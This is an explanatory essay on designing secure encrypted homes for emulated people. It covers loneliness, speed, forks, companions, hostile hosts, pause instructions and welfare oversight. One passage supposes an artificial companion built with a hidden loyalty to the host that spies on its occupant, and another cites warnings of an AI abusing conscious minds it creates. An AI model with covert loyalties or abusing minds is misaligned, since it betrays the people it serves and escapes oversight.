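| Speed (biological person = 1) | What a 0.1-second delay feels like | Greatest distance with a tolerance of 0.2 subjective seconds | Subjective wait for a ten-minute block |
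|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 seconds | 3 million km | 6 seconds |
| 1 | 0.1 seconds | 30,000 km | 10 minutes |
| 1,000 | 100 seconds | 30 km | 6.9 days |
| 1,000,000 | 28 hours | 30 metres | 19 years |

In a slow encrypted home, long-distance signal delays feel short. At a hundredth of human speed, Ana could chat with a friend on the Moon without noticing the delay, as long as the friend ran at the same speed.

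The futurist Keith Henson allowed a longer delay of two subjective seconds, and concluded that people at a million times human speed would split into separate cultures, each within a radius of about 300 metres. Hanson objected in *Henson On Ems* that human cultures held together even when messages took weeks. He is probably right about cultures, but many people in a culture held together by letters could still be lonely. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects emulated people to cluster at a few standard speeds, each about eight times the next, and cities to have separate regions for them. The speed chosen for Ana's home would therefore also affect who her neighbours are.

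Protection against rewinding adds to the delay. If a trusted person 1,000 kilometres away has to approve every input, each approval takes at least 6.7 milliseconds, which feels like 6.7 seconds at 1,000 times human speed. A scheme that uses up a hundred two-secret devices per input would make calls very expensive, because a subjective hour of conversation at five inputs per subjective second would use up 1.8 million devices.

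### A right to run at a sociable speed

Running at the wrong speed can isolate an emulated person even when nobody blocks their messages. In a 2013 talk, Sandberg asked whether a human emulation has a right to live in real time so that it can interact with biological society, according to io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*. This became known as a time-rate right. In the paper behind the talk, Sandberg argued that human rights usually depend on dealing with other people and institutions, which someone running at the wrong speed can't do. He also proposed "I/O rights", which are rights to send and receive messages. Contact within a virtual community would not be enough, because events in the physical world can affect emulated people who have no say in them.

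Hanson quotes the paper in *Random Rights Are Bad* and objects that such rights take options away. Running an emulation costs roughly in proportion to its speed, so a rule requiring real time would raise costs a thousandfold for someone who could afford to live only at a thousandth of human speed. Many such people might therefore never exist. Hanson compares the rule to a law requiring a waiter and a tablecloth at every meal, which would close food trucks. He says the reasoning behind such rights would also require us to stop people from living in remote places or refusing to own a smartphone.

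One commenter replied that people could waive these rights, just as nobody may force you to live on a remote island but you may choose to move there. If waivers were allowed, Hanson's objection would be much weaker against a right for people in imposed homes. He accepts in the same post that there are good reasons to stop anyone from forcing emulated people into lives they didn't choose. Waivers would still need oversight, since a person who can't pay for a faster life may sign one without much choice.

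An occupant like Ana needs to run at a speed that the people she cares about can match, with enough access to the outside world to deal with doctors, courts and the people who maintain her hardware. Calendar speed is probably the wrong standard for her, because if all her friends run at a hundredth of human speed, a right to real time would separate her from them.

### Guests

In a virtual home, Ana may feel no difference between a friend on a call and a friend in the room, but the friend takes a much greater risk by coming inside. During a call, he runs in his own home. If he visits, he runs in Ana's, where she has the powers that a host has over its tenants. She could read his mind, copy him or refuse to let him leave.

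Few people would trust anyone that much. Ben could protect himself by running his own sealed home inside Ana's, but the slowdowns would then multiply. If each layer slows its contents by a factor of 100, Ana runs at a hundredth of normal speed and Ben at a ten-thousandth, so he experiences 36 seconds for every hour she does. If each layer slows them by a factor of 1,000, he needs a million hours of clock time, or about 114 years, to experience a one-hour visit.

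Ana also takes a risk, because her guest arrives through the host as a vast file, and a captive has no reliable source of copies of her friends. A signature can show that someone with Ben's key approved the file, but not that he did so freely. It is also hard for a guest to go home. Sending a file leaves the original in place, so Ben would normally visit by sending a fork. If the line then failed, the fork would be stuck in Ana's home while Ben carried on outside. Calls provide nearly all the same company, so it makes sense to bring people inside mainly when Ana expects to lose the line.

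### A community sealed in together

In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2019) arrived at the idea of a sealed community while considering whether running the same emulated life many times is worth more than running it once. Kent imagines lives created only because a human life is good in itself, and run on an isolated computer that nobody outside observes. But Kent concedes that a single life in isolation might be miserable, and so not good at all.

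Kent suggests emulating a large community whose members meet one another, over many generations if need be. Kent prefers this to giving the emulated person a world in which they only seem to meet many others, because it may be impossible to simulate the experience of meeting people without simulating the people, and because a life lived under such a deception may have no value even if it feels pleasant. Kent doesn't try to prove that a community would be enough, and assumes it is as large and long-lasting as a good life requires.

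This has several technical advantages. A single layer of encryption covers everyone, so they all live at the same speed. The host never handles their conversations, and one counter can protect them all from rewinding because the controller treats the whole village as one state. But computing costs grow with the population, so a village of 150 costs roughly 150 times as much to run as Ana alone. A thief who has no use for one person he can't exploit has even less reason to run 150.

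Cryptography would protect the villagers from the host, but only ordinary software and agreed rules would protect them from one another. A bully who took control of that software would have the same powers as a hostile host, and the other villagers could not appeal to an outside court. Villagers would also have to join before anyone seals the home. Someone who would happily live beside Ana in normal times may not accept the risk of being stolen with her. Hanson predicts that a voluntary version will arise for economic reasons, with employers copying whole teams who socialise mainly with each other and retire together.

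### Forks

If no friend will join her, Ana could copy herself and live with the copy. If the home's program does a fixed amount of work at each step, both Anas would run at half speed unless the host supplied more computing. They could still talk normally, since they would be equally slow. *Secure homes for digital people* describes a home that can negotiate with the outside world for resources and pause until they arrive, but a hostile host has little reason to agree.

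Ana and her fork would probably find it easy to trust each other, because they have the same secrets and loyalties when they split. Hanson, an economist, expects copies of one person to trust each other more than relatives or identical twins do today. But he also predicts that copies will bond better if they avoid meeting directly, and that social gatherings will usually include only one copy of anybody. These are guesses, but a new fork would have no news for Ana and would already know all her stories. The two could spend a few months in different parts of the home so that they have something to tell each other when they meet again, though by then they might also have started to disagree.

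Ana and her fork would have equal claims to a home designed for one person to control. If the host had cut the home off, forking would also have doubled the number of captives. The second Ana remembers deciding to fork and so agreed to it in a sense, but she may feel differently once she learns that she is the one who exists to provide company. Changing the fork to make her more interesting would raise further ethical problems. It would also require access to Ana's own code, and she may have given up that access so that nobody could talk her into revealing the code.

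### Artificial companions

An artificial companion can run inside the home from the first day, and nothing Ana tells it has to leave the home. In 2016, Hanson thought that intelligent artificial characters would usually be too expensive for emulated people's virtual worlds. He assumed that emulations would arrive while other AI was less than halfway to human ability. That assumption now looks unreliable, since millions of people already talk to chatbots as companions.

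The main difficulty is knowing what the companion was built to do. If its makers gave it a hidden loyalty to the host, it could spy on Ana inside her own home. A reader of Christiano's post suggested an open project to collect trustworthy companions, either AIs or emulated people with long records of good behaviour. Ana could store a few of them before her home was sealed. Public inspection would make a hidden loyalty harder to maintain, though it couldn't rule one out.

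Kent's objection also applies here. A companion convincing enough to replace a friend may have experiences. If it does, Ana has sealed another person in with her. If it doesn't, she is alone in the house with a pleasant voice, and would still be in solitary confinement under the UN definition, which depends on human contact.

| Source of company | Whom Ana has to trust | Extra computing | What it costs in privacy | Does it need an open line? |
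|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to another home | Her friend, and the security of the friend's home | Little | The friend hears what she says; the host sees when she calls | Yes |
| Guest without a sealed home | The guest's file; the guest has to trust her completely | About one more mind | The guest sees her home; she could read the guest's mind | Only to arrive or leave |
| Guest in a sealed home | The guest's file and software | One more mind, with both slowdowns multiplied | The guest sees what she shows them | Only to arrive or leave |
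| Community | Her neighbours and whoever controls the shared software | One more mind for each neighbour | Neighbours see her; the host doesn't | No |
| Fork | Herself, until the two diverge | One more mind, or half speed for both | The fork already knows everything up to the split | No |
| Artificial companion | Its makers and inspectors | From little to one more mind | None, if it runs inside and is honest | No |

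### What conversation gives away

Ana loses some privacy when she contacts outsiders, even if nobody breaks the encryption. The host can see when her home sends messages and how long they are, so it may work out that she calls somebody every evening and hangs up early when they argue. Her home could hide this by mixing real messages into a constant stream of meaningless encrypted data, but that would mean paying for a line that is always busy.

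The people she talks to learn far more than that. If she speaks for half an hour a day at 150 words a minute, she produces about 1.6 million words a year. That may be far more than an attacker needs to train an imitation of her. A reader of Christiano's post pointed out that surprisingly little material might be enough for a model that had already learned to imitate people in general. Anything she says depends on what is going on in her mind, so it may reveal some of it. Details of her home's internal workings would make the imitation more accurate, which is a reason to keep even the timing of the home's calculations uniform.

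An attacker can bypass much of the protection of a single timeline by practising on an imitation of Ana. He can rewind the model as often as he likes, then tell the real Ana only the story that worked best. The model doesn't need to contain her password, as long as it predicts what would persuade her to reveal it. Its predictions may be wrong, especially about memories she has never mentioned, in which case the attacker wastes his one chance with the real Ana.

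The reader proposed two remedies and admitted that both would make lasting friendships with outsiders difficult. One is a program that rewrites everything Ana sends to remove her habits of speech. It would also remove her jokes and hesitations, so her messages to friends would read like official correspondence. The program can't hide her decisions. If she always gives in to people who mention her sister, her rewritten replies will still reveal that.

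The other remedy is for Ana to talk only to people who won't build such a model and who keep as little as possible of what she tells them. But a friend who keeps nothing can't ask how the garden is coming along or remember what upset her last week. A reasonable compromise would be to use the rewriting program with strangers and the host, and to talk to trusted friends without it, over encrypted calls to other secure homes. Since every new friend begins as a stranger, Ana would still have to let people hear more of her before she was certain of them, as people do now.

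### Does company at a distance relieve loneliness?

Researchers cannot yet test a call between two emulated people, who might find virtual touch as real as anything else in their lives. Trials with biological people can show whether company still helps when it comes through a machine, and whether it matters that the other party is a person.

The most useful comparison is in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), which reports a randomised trial of 296 first-semester students. For two weeks, they either texted another student every day, chatted with a supportive AI friend called Sam, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only those who texted a person were less lonely afterwards. Sam relieved bad moods better than journaling did but was no better at reducing loneliness.

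Even text from a near-stranger helped, which is encouraging for slow or narrow connections between homes. But the paired students had met briefly in person first, and it isn't clear that Sam remembered earlier conversations, according to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Both of these might have favoured the human partners.

Sam also expressed more empathy than the students did. Lead author Ruo-Ning Li suggests that the students may have missed the chance to give something back, as they were more likely to reply in kind to a person. A trial by Jiang, Yeung and colleagues (2025, *Prosocial Engagement Reduces Loneliness Among Older Adults Through*) fits this explanation. The researchers randomly assigned 375 people aged 50 to 70 either to take classes about mental health or to volunteer by telephone, supporting lonely older people who lived alone.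 Volunteering made the volunteers less lonely. If this holds for emulated people, Ana should be able to look after somebody as well as be looked after, and a line that only brings her cheerful messages wouldn't allow that.

The evidence on virtual reality is thinner. The review *Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults* describes one study in which immersive virtual reality reduced loneliness. It also covers five studies of apps, with mixed results. One program helped people in rural areas and senior housing but made no difference in assisted living, where people perhaps had more company already. Wang, Song and Zhang (2026), in *Strengthening social belonging through VR-Based Group dance*, assigned 94 older women to six weeks of either group dancing in virtual reality or light conventional exercise. The two programs differ in the activity as well as the headset,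 so the comparison can't show what virtual reality adds. Sarkar, Tate and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Acceptability of Collaborative Augmented Reality for Older Adults and Companions*, set out only the plan for the trial that most closely matches Christiano's call, in which older adults and companions would share an augmented space with photorealistic avatars. The case for video rests mostly on the reasonable guess that it should do at least as well as the text and telephone contact that these trials tested.

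#### Artificial company

AI companions seem to help in the moment. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), a set of studies in the Journal of Consumer Research, found that they relieve loneliness. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, a companion relieved it more than watching YouTube or journaling did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The student trial suggests that this relief may not leave people less lonely after two weeks.

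Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger and longer trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, by text or in one of two voices. On average, loneliness and time spent socialising both fell very slightly, but since everybody used a chatbot, the season or something else could explain both changes. People who used it for longer each day ended up lonelier, but they had chosen how long to talk. This version of the paper reports small advantages for voice over text, while the abstract of another version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions, so a designer shouldn't count on a warm voice to help.

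One study of everyday use suggests that time with an AI can replace time with people. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to artificial characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who stayed more engaged with the chatbots had lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with people in person. The links were weak, and the study can't show which came first.

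The best evidence for displacement comes from *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which also met others in person more often. Among the 442 who answered a survey two weeks later, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. These effects are small, and the participants knew which group they were in. Mood and general well-being did not improve measurably.

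In a cut-off home, Ana has no people for an artificial companion to displace, so these studies give no reason to deny her one. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of the student trial, thinks such companions could be valuable for people more isolated than students. In a connected home, AI helpers as well as artificial friends could displace people. Most participants in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues used ChatGPT mainly for work and practical tasks, and some said that without it they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues instead. If an AI helper can answer every question Ana has about her roses, she has one less reason to call a neighbour who grows them.

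## Preparing for a host who cuts off all contact

If the host cuts off contact, an artificial companion or a neighbour sealed in with Ana can still keep her company, but everyone else can reach her only if the host passes on their messages. Christiano conceded this to the reader who had raised solitary confinement, but added that a captive could still pause or find things to do at home. The rest of the argument depended on what the host wants.

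### The argument over captivity

The critic answered that a captive who finds things to do at home is in solitary confinement, and that the only alternative is to shut down. The host can also shut the captive down for good whenever it likes. This is all true, and a cut-off home meets the UN definition of solitary confinement however pleasant it is. But Ana is better off pausing herself than being shut down by the host, because she sets the conditions for waking up and loses nothing inside her home as long as the host keeps her file.

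The critic doubted that it would. A host presumably takes Ana to get something out of running her, such as labour or a password. If she refuses to run on its terms, it has no reason to keep her. The design therefore helps only against hosts that would enslave her but not delete her, and the critic wondered how many of those there would be.

A defender of the design replied that its purpose was to discourage the host. A thief who knew he couldn't exploit Ana wouldn't try to run her, which is better for her than being forced to obey him. The critic granted that the design would ruin a company that offered cheap hosting and secretly put its tenants to work, but still worried about deletion. The defender thought the host was unlikely to have the only copy, and added that even if it did, death might be better than slavery and torture, and anyone who disagreed could leave their code unprotected.

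The claim that the host has no reason to run Ana is convincing if the host wants work or secrets, but less convincing if it wants a ransom. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) warn in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a blackmailer could threaten to hurt a simulated copy of someone's loved ones. A sealed home makes that threat much weaker, but a thief could still threaten to delete Ana or keep her cut off unless her family pays. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, someone who predicts that his target won't give in has no reason to make a threat. A family known never to pay ransoms would therefore deter thieves, but a thief who stole Ana anyway would have less reason to keep her intact. A reward for returning her file might help, if it more than covered the cost of storage but was too small to make stealing her worthwhile.

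The critic's claim that the host has no reason to keep her is also a little too strong. Storing a file costs far less than running a person, and a thief might keep it for decades in case somebody breaks the cipher. Ana may be more likely to be forgotten on an old disk than deleted on the first day, though she wouldn't notice the difference unless someone ran her again.

A host who only wants to hurt Ana doesn't need a profit, and may pay for her electricity just to keep her alone. But she can pause, and he can't see into the home to learn whether she is suffering or asleep. She can also refuse to read his messages. If the emulation is deterministic, his best remaining way to hurt her is probably exact replay, which the counter doesn't prevent. He could save the inputs from her first days of captivity and make her live through those days a thousand times. Philosophers disagree about whether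 an identical second run adds to the suffering, but a cautious designer should assume that it does. He can only replay days that she has already lived through, which is a good reason for her to pause early.

### Why encryption can't keep the line open

Security engineers distinguish secrecy and integrity from availability, which means that a system works when its users need it. Encryption and signatures protect Ana's secrecy and integrity because breaking either would take a calculation too hard for the host. But the host can store her file without ever running it, which takes no such calculation, so encryption can't prevent it. *Secure homes for digital people* acknowledges that even if the obfuscation works, a malicious operator can still kill the occupant prematurely.

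The same gap appears in secure multiparty computation, in which several participants compute something together without revealing their inputs to one another. *Information-theoretic security without an honest majority* (2007) presents six methods that keep the inputs private and the results correct however many participants are corrupt. In some cases, a single participant can still stop the whole computation, which the paper describes as the tradeoff for tolerating so many corrupt participants.

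Cryptography can sometimes show who is to blame. *Secure Multiparty Computation with Partial Fairness* (2010) defines a stricter standard, under which the honest participants learn the identity of a corrupt participant who caused the stop. Most multiparty protocols meet it, according to the paper. This wouldn't restore contact with Ana, but it might help her friends if her host blamed the telephone company. The evidence would have to reach them by a route the host didn't control.

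#### Cleve's result on fairness

The best-known theorem about participants who quit concerns coin tossing. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, considered two computers that try to agree on a random bit by exchanging messages over r rounds. The bias of a bit is the difference between its chance of being 0 and one half. Suppose that when both computers are honest, they end up with the same bit with a probability of at least 1/2 + ε. Cleve proved that at least one of them can then cheat in a way that gives the honest computer's bit a bias of at least

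ε / (4r + 1)

If honest computers always agree, ε is 1/2. In a protocol with 100 rounds, a cheat can therefore bias the coin by at least 1/802, so one side comes up at least 50.12% of the time. More rounds lower this minimum, but never to zero.

A computer can cheat without breaking any encryption. At every point in the protocol, each computer has a fallback bit that it would output if the other one quit. The two fallback bits are independent before the computers exchange messages, but by the end they have to match more often than chance. This agreement has to develop in between, and a computer can use it to bias the result by checking its own fallback bit and deciding whether to quit now or one round later. Cleve listed 4r + 1 simple quitting strategies and showed that their average bias is at least ε/(4r + 1), so at least one of them must achieve that much bias.

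Cleve extended the result to larger groups in which half the computers are faulty and can talk to one another privately. Some set of about half the group can bias an honest member's bit by at least ε/(4src + 1), for s computers and c communication channels. When fewer than half are faulty, protocols he cites reduce the bias to almost nothing.

Cleve's theorem doesn't prove that a host can refuse to deliver messages. In Cleve's setup, the honest computer still outputs a bit after the other one quits, whereas Ana can't take another step if her host stops running her. The theorem also leaves fairness possible for some tasks. *Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Gordon, Hazay and colleagues, 2008) informally defines fairness as a guarantee that if one party receives its output, the other does too. Cryptographers had come to believe that two parties who distrust each other could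 compute nothing interesting with complete fairness, but Gordon and colleagues found fair protocols for several nontrivial functions. *A full characterization of functions that imply fair coin tossing* explains that Cleve's theorem rules out only functions that could be used to toss a fair coin.

Complete fairness wouldn't get Ana a telephone call, because a host that receives nothing and delivers nothing satisfies the definition. Fairness matters more if she and the host bargain. Suppose the host offers her a letter from her sister in exchange for translating a document. If Ana sends the whole translation first, the host can keep it and never deliver the letter. She would do better to trade one page of the translation for one paragraph of the letter at a time, so that neither can gain much by quitting.

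### Why a backup may not bring her back

The defender had assumed that another copy of Ana would survive somewhere. The critic replied that the single timeline makes such copies nearly useless. A backup can't catch up without every signed input Ana has received since it was made, and it can't receive new input without her signing device. A hostile host that has Ana probably has both the device and the latest inputs.

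The device probably hasn't kept a record of Ana's inputs. The critic assumed that it would sign only a short fingerprint of each one, because sending it everything she sees and hears would take so much bandwidth that people might as well run her on the device. Someone else therefore has to store the full inputs. If Ana spends two hours a day on calls that use one megabit per second, the calls alone produce about 330 gigabytes a year.

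Another drawback of a complete record is that a year-old backup takes a year to catch up on a machine that runs her at her usual speed. During that year, she hears last year's conversations again, believing they are live, and nobody can say anything new to her. A nightly backup shortens this to a day at most, but only if the backup and the inputs leave the host's building every night.

Reviving a copy of Ana doesn't free the captive either. If the host still has the original, her friends now have a second Ana while the first is still cut off. This may console her family, and the captive might be glad that someone is looking after her sister. But a plan is incomplete if it counts the captive as rescued because a copy is safe.

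### Ways to limit the damage

The most direct remedy is to run Ana on several hosts at once, so that no single host can switch her off. *Information-theoretic security without an honest majority* cites a proof that if each pair of participants shares private keys, a group can securely compute any function if and only if fewer than a third of its members are corrupt. With a broadcast channel, which lets everybody receive the same message, the limit rises to just under half. Four hosts could therefore tolerate one corrupt host, and five with a broadcast channel could tolerate two. But the hosts would have to exchange messages throughout the computation, which would slow Ana down even more, and hosts that look independent may have the same owner.

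A cheaper version uses the same exact replays that a cruel host could abuse. A second host runs Ana on the same signed inputs as the first, a moment later, so both always hold the same person. A neutral party keeps the signing device. If the first host drops out, the second carries on with new signed inputs, while the first can only replay old ones. This roughly doubles the cost, and on some views two people are living Ana's life the whole time.

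Trustees can store the input record and authorise a restart if Ana's device is lost. They shouldn't each hold the whole key for this. *Keeping long-term passwords secured* describes how the organisations that certify websites split their most sensitive keys into shares, which different people carry to separate storage sites. The method is Shamir secret sharing. To let any three of five trustees recover a key k, Ana picks two random numbers, a and b, and works out

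f(x) = k + ax + bx²

using remainders after division by a large prime. The first trustee gets f(1), the second f(2), and so on. Three points determine the curve and therefore k, while two points reveal nothing about it. If each trustee has an independent 10% chance of dying or losing their share, the chance that too few remain is about 0.9%. The chance that three of them are corrupt is the same if each has a 10% chance of being so.

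The critic also considered letting Ana restart from an old backup without the missing inputs, once a group of trusted people had confirmed that her main copy was lost. She would then lose everything she had experienced since the backup. The critic asked whether anyone would be happy to go back to who they were ten years ago, and wanted a small, definite limit on the loss. With monthly backups, she would lose at most a month from before the host cut contact, but she would also lose everything she experienced afterwards. Allowing rollback also brings back a risk that the single timeline had removed, because a host could rewind her by deceiving the trusted group. Ana could allow only one rollback and have her home tell her when it has happened.

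Earlier in the exchange, the critic suggested an outside agency that would regularly check that everybody was running. It would punish hosts who couldn't show that the people in their care were getting computing time, or that they still held an up-to-date copy of each one. This would give the host a reason to keep Ana, which none of the cryptography does. But if the agency only checked that she was running, a host could pass while blocking all her calls, so it should also test whether messages get through. It would also need to distinguish a pause Ana chose from one the host imposed, and it couldn't punish a thief without finding them first.

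| Remedy | What it can save | What it depends on | What Ana may still lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several hosts computing together | Her running and her contact | More than two thirds of the hosts being honest, or more than half with a broadcast channel | Speed, and everything if enough hosts conspire |
| A second host running the same inputs | Her running and her contact | A neutral party with the signing device | Any inputs that hadn't reached the second host |
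| Input records held by trustees | Her whole history up to the cut-off | A complete record and a way to sign new inputs | Whatever happened after the line went dead |
| Limited rollback | A recent version of her | Trustees whom the host can't deceive | Everything since the backup, and some protection against rewinding |
| Outside agency | Her running, and her contact if the agency tests it | A host that the agency can find and punish | Everything, if the host ignores the penalty |

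For a person who lives with an ordinary commercial host, the second host and the trustees are probably the best value, with the agency as a backup. These remedies do little for a stolen Ana whose thief has the signing device and no known address, so she needs a plan that works from inside the home.

### A standing instruction

Ana could decide in advance what her home should do if everyone falls silent. One such instruction has three parts:

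1. If two subjective days pass without an authenticated message from someone she trusts, the home pauses her.
2. Each time a trusted timestamp shows that another clock year has passed, the home wakes her for ten minutes.
3. If an authenticated message arrives, the home wakes her at once.

In a century of captivity, she wakes 100 times for ten minutes each, or about 17 hours in total. Including the two days before the pause, she spends less than three subjective days alone. Without the pause, she could experience the full hundred years alone if the host ran her at ordinary human speed.

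She wakes for ten minutes each year so that she can change her mind. She might want longer pauses, a few weeks in the garden, or no more waking at all. The home's software can check for messages while she is paused, so if she were certain she would never want to change the instruction, it could leave her paused until a friend got through.

| What the home does when messages stop | Time alone in a century, if she runs at ordinary speed | Main drawback |
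|---|---|---|
| Keeps running | 100 years | Prolonged solitary confinement |
| Pauses after two days, wakes her for a day each year | 102 days | Over three months alone |
| Pauses after two days, wakes her for ten minutes each year | 2 days and 17 hours | Little time to think |
| Pauses after two days, wakes her only for an authenticated message | 2 days | She can't reconsider |
| Stops at once unless someone outside approves every step | Almost none | Every network fault stops her |

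The last option would give the counter's job to a trusted person outside and require that person's signature even for steps in which nothing arrives. A host that cut off contact would lose the signatures it needed to run her, so it could hardly keep her in solitude. She would have to wait for a round trip for every approval, but that may be tolerable in a slow encrypted home, where she would barely notice a tenth of a second of outside time.

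The yearly waking depends on the host's cooperation, because a host that blocks everything also blocks the timestamps, and without them Ana stays paused. A genuine timestamp proves that a date has arrived, but not how long ago. The host could collect a hundred years of timestamps and deliver them all in one afternoon. Ana would have her ten-minute wakings one after another, each time believing that only one more year had passed. If the host could forge timestamps, it could wake her far more often than she had agreed to, and a thousand false years would add almost a week to her time alone. The home should therefore limit the total number of wakings and, once the limit is reached, keep her paused until a friend writes.

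A host with a friend's stolen key could also get around the two-day limit by sending a short greeting every other day, so that the pause never begins. The home could make this harder by requiring messages from two different people. The instruction also works only if the host runs it. If the host doesn't, Ana spends no more time alone, but she can't wake up either.

The time limits also have to suit her speed. At a slowdown of 1,000, two subjective days take five and a half years, and each ten-minute waking lasts a week. Above a slowdown of about 52,600, ten subjective minutes take longer than a year, so the next waking is due before the last one has ended. At 1,000 times human speed, two subjective days pass in less than three minutes, so an ordinary network fault could trigger the pause. The third part of the instruction limits the harm by waking her as soon as the connection returns.

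Even if everything works, a pause prevents most of Ana's loneliness but not the separation that causes it. She still misses a hundred years of other people's lives. Six wakings take an hour, so six years pass outside for every hour she is awake. Her parents would probably die before she had been awake for one subjective day after the pause began, and any friends who ran without pausing might no longer know her. When someone rescued her, she would be physically unchanged and less than three days older, but her money, profession and perhaps her language would be out of date.

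### Whether the choice is free

Once the host has cut her off, Ana can live alone, pause to avoid experiencing the isolation, or end her life. She has a real choice among these options, but it doesn't amount to consent because the host has taken away the one she wanted and had a right to. A robber's victim likewise doesn't consent when he chooses to hand over his wallet. The host therefore can't use her voluntary pause as a defense, and nobody should hold her to a promise she made to regain contact.

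If the connection fails because an honest host has gone bankrupt, nobody is coercing the emulated person, though her options are just as poor. Her complaint is against whoever promised to keep her connected and did not plan for a failure.

Ana can write a standing instruction more freely than she could make a decision in captivity, because she still has friends to consult and no one is threatening her. But when she wakes up after thirty years, she may disagree with it. Letting her change it respects her present wishes, but it also gives the host a chance to talk her into a change that suits the host. Her home could reduce that risk by showing her only authenticated messages while she is awake.

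Ending her life needs a stronger safeguard, because she could choose it in a moment of despair. A designer might require her to ask at three yearly wakings in a row, but she would experience all three requests within half an hour. To give her time to reconsider, the delay has to pass in subjective time, which means more time alone. The home could instead treat any request to die as a request for an indefinite pause, which would end her experience just as completely but leave her friends a chance to reach her.

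Some people would still reasonably prefer deletion. A paused file is safe only until someone breaks the cipher, and Ana may dread waking up under that person's control. But she can't be sure of deleting herself. Her home can destroy its current contents and stop running, but the host may have kept earlier files, which it could replay with the old inputs or decrypt later.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that digital people might have a legal option to be turned off. Anyone with a saved copy could easily bring such a person back, so they also raise the possibility of a right to leave certain conditions permanently, with a ban on reloading copies that had objected to being reloaded. They would require designers to give every sentient digital mind, which could be an AI system or an emulated person, some way to express a desire to leave its circumstances.

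Ana's home meets that design requirement, since she can write "let me out" as often as she likes. In a cut-off home, though, only the host receives the message. The requirement protects her only if someone independent of the host can receive her request and has the power to act on it. If she can no longer reach that person, that should also be a reason for her home to pause, even if the host still lets her talk to everybody else.

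## Checking the welfare of someone nobody can observe

A secure home keeps out people who want to help its occupant as well as people who want to hurt them. If Ana has been miserable for a year, neither her sister nor a doctor nor a judge can find out by examining the computer. The same secrecy hides whatever Ana does to others in her home. She has complete control of a powerful computer and no witnesses, so she could create other minds there and torment them.

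### Other minds inside the home

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose principles for a society that humans share with digital minds. They warn of "mind crime", in which an AI creates conscious beings within its own mind and abuses them, and they suggest that protective rules may have to cover even an AI's private thoughts. An emulated person with spare computing power could also create and abuse conscious beings inside her private home.

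Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can house a digital mind, including by monitoring privately owned computers. Otherwise someone could create, imprison, copy or kill such a mind without anyone outside noticing. They compare the service they have in mind to child protection agencies. Inspectors with these powers might discover that a thief was holding Ana, but they would also have grounds to search her home. Bostrom and Shulman note that cryptography could make some things easier to hide, and a secure home is an extreme example.

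*Do No Harm Policy for Minds in Other Substrates* (Ziesche and Yampolskiy, 2019) considers a future in which each person has a private simulated universe. Few people would be happy there alone, so each universe would need other characters, and some of those might be able to suffer. The owner might hurt them on purpose, or unknowingly because the characters' minds are so unlike a human's. They might also suffer for reasons unrelated to the owner, such as boredom if they experience time at a different speed.

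The proposed remedy is an extra sense that would make owners perceive measurements of suffering in the characters they deal with. Once the suffering passed a threshold, owners would have to stop whatever was causing it, and if they didn't, the system could stop it for them. Ziesche and Yampolskiy prefer internal measurements to complaints because a character can fake a complaint. The sensor would protect characters better from carelessness than from cruelty. Ziesche and Yampolskiy admit that an owner could get around it by ordering one character to hurt another, and that a sadist might not mind what it revealed. In a secure home, Ana could also delete the sensor, unless whoever sealed the home had put it beyond her control.

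An inspector would also have to distinguish suffering from acting. Bostrom and Shulman think it is acceptable for a contented digital actor to play someone in pain, as human actors do, unless the performance creates an inner character who really suffers. The inspector couldn't tell whether this had happened by watching the scene, and would need access to the performers' inner workings.

### Does an encrypted mind feel anything?

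All this assumes that there is someone inside to protect. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes functionalism as the view that mental states depend on how a system is organised rather than what it is made of. Computational functionalism, which adds that the mind is at least partly computation, is probably the dominant view among computer scientists, though it rests on several claims that a critic can dispute separately. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a sufficiently accurate emulation of a human brain would be conscious.

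Supporters of integrated information theory disagree because they locate consciousness in a system's physical cause-and-effect structure. *Consciousness* (2014) compares a simulated brain to a simulated star, which doesn't bend space around the computer. The computer's physical circuits would probably form many tiny units, each with very little consciousness. On this theory, Ana has no human experience on an ordinary computer, encrypted or not. Encryption raises a further question only for people who think she would be conscious without it.

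In his 2014 talk *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, Aaronson describes a thought experiment he credits to his former student Andy Drucker. Suppose someone runs a simulation of your brain under homomorphic encryption and hides the only decryption key in another galaxy. To everyone in this galaxy, the computer appears to be shuffling random strings. Aaronson asks whether it still produces your consciousness.

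A writer who posts under a pseudonym, jessicata (2025), in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, argues that it probably is. The heart of the argument has five steps:

1. A digital computer running a brain emulation can be conscious.
2. Homomorphic encryption can be secure against any computer that physics allows.
3. Encrypting the emulation doesn't remove its consciousness if the key is close at hand.
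4. Moving the key a centimetre further away makes no difference, and neither does the next centimetre, up to a distance of one light-year.
5. Destroying the distant key makes no difference either.

Anyone who accepts the third step will find it hard to reject the fourth and fifth. Moving the key doesn't change the computation, and destroying the key a light-year away can't affect the computer immediately unless something travels faster than light. If destroying the key did end the person's consciousness, somebody who later guessed the key would presumably bring it back. One commenter in the thread *[LINK] Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?* imagined an office worker who gets a key wet and can no longer read an encrypted colleague's replies. The worker can no longer prove that the colleague is conscious, but has no reason to think the colleague has changed.

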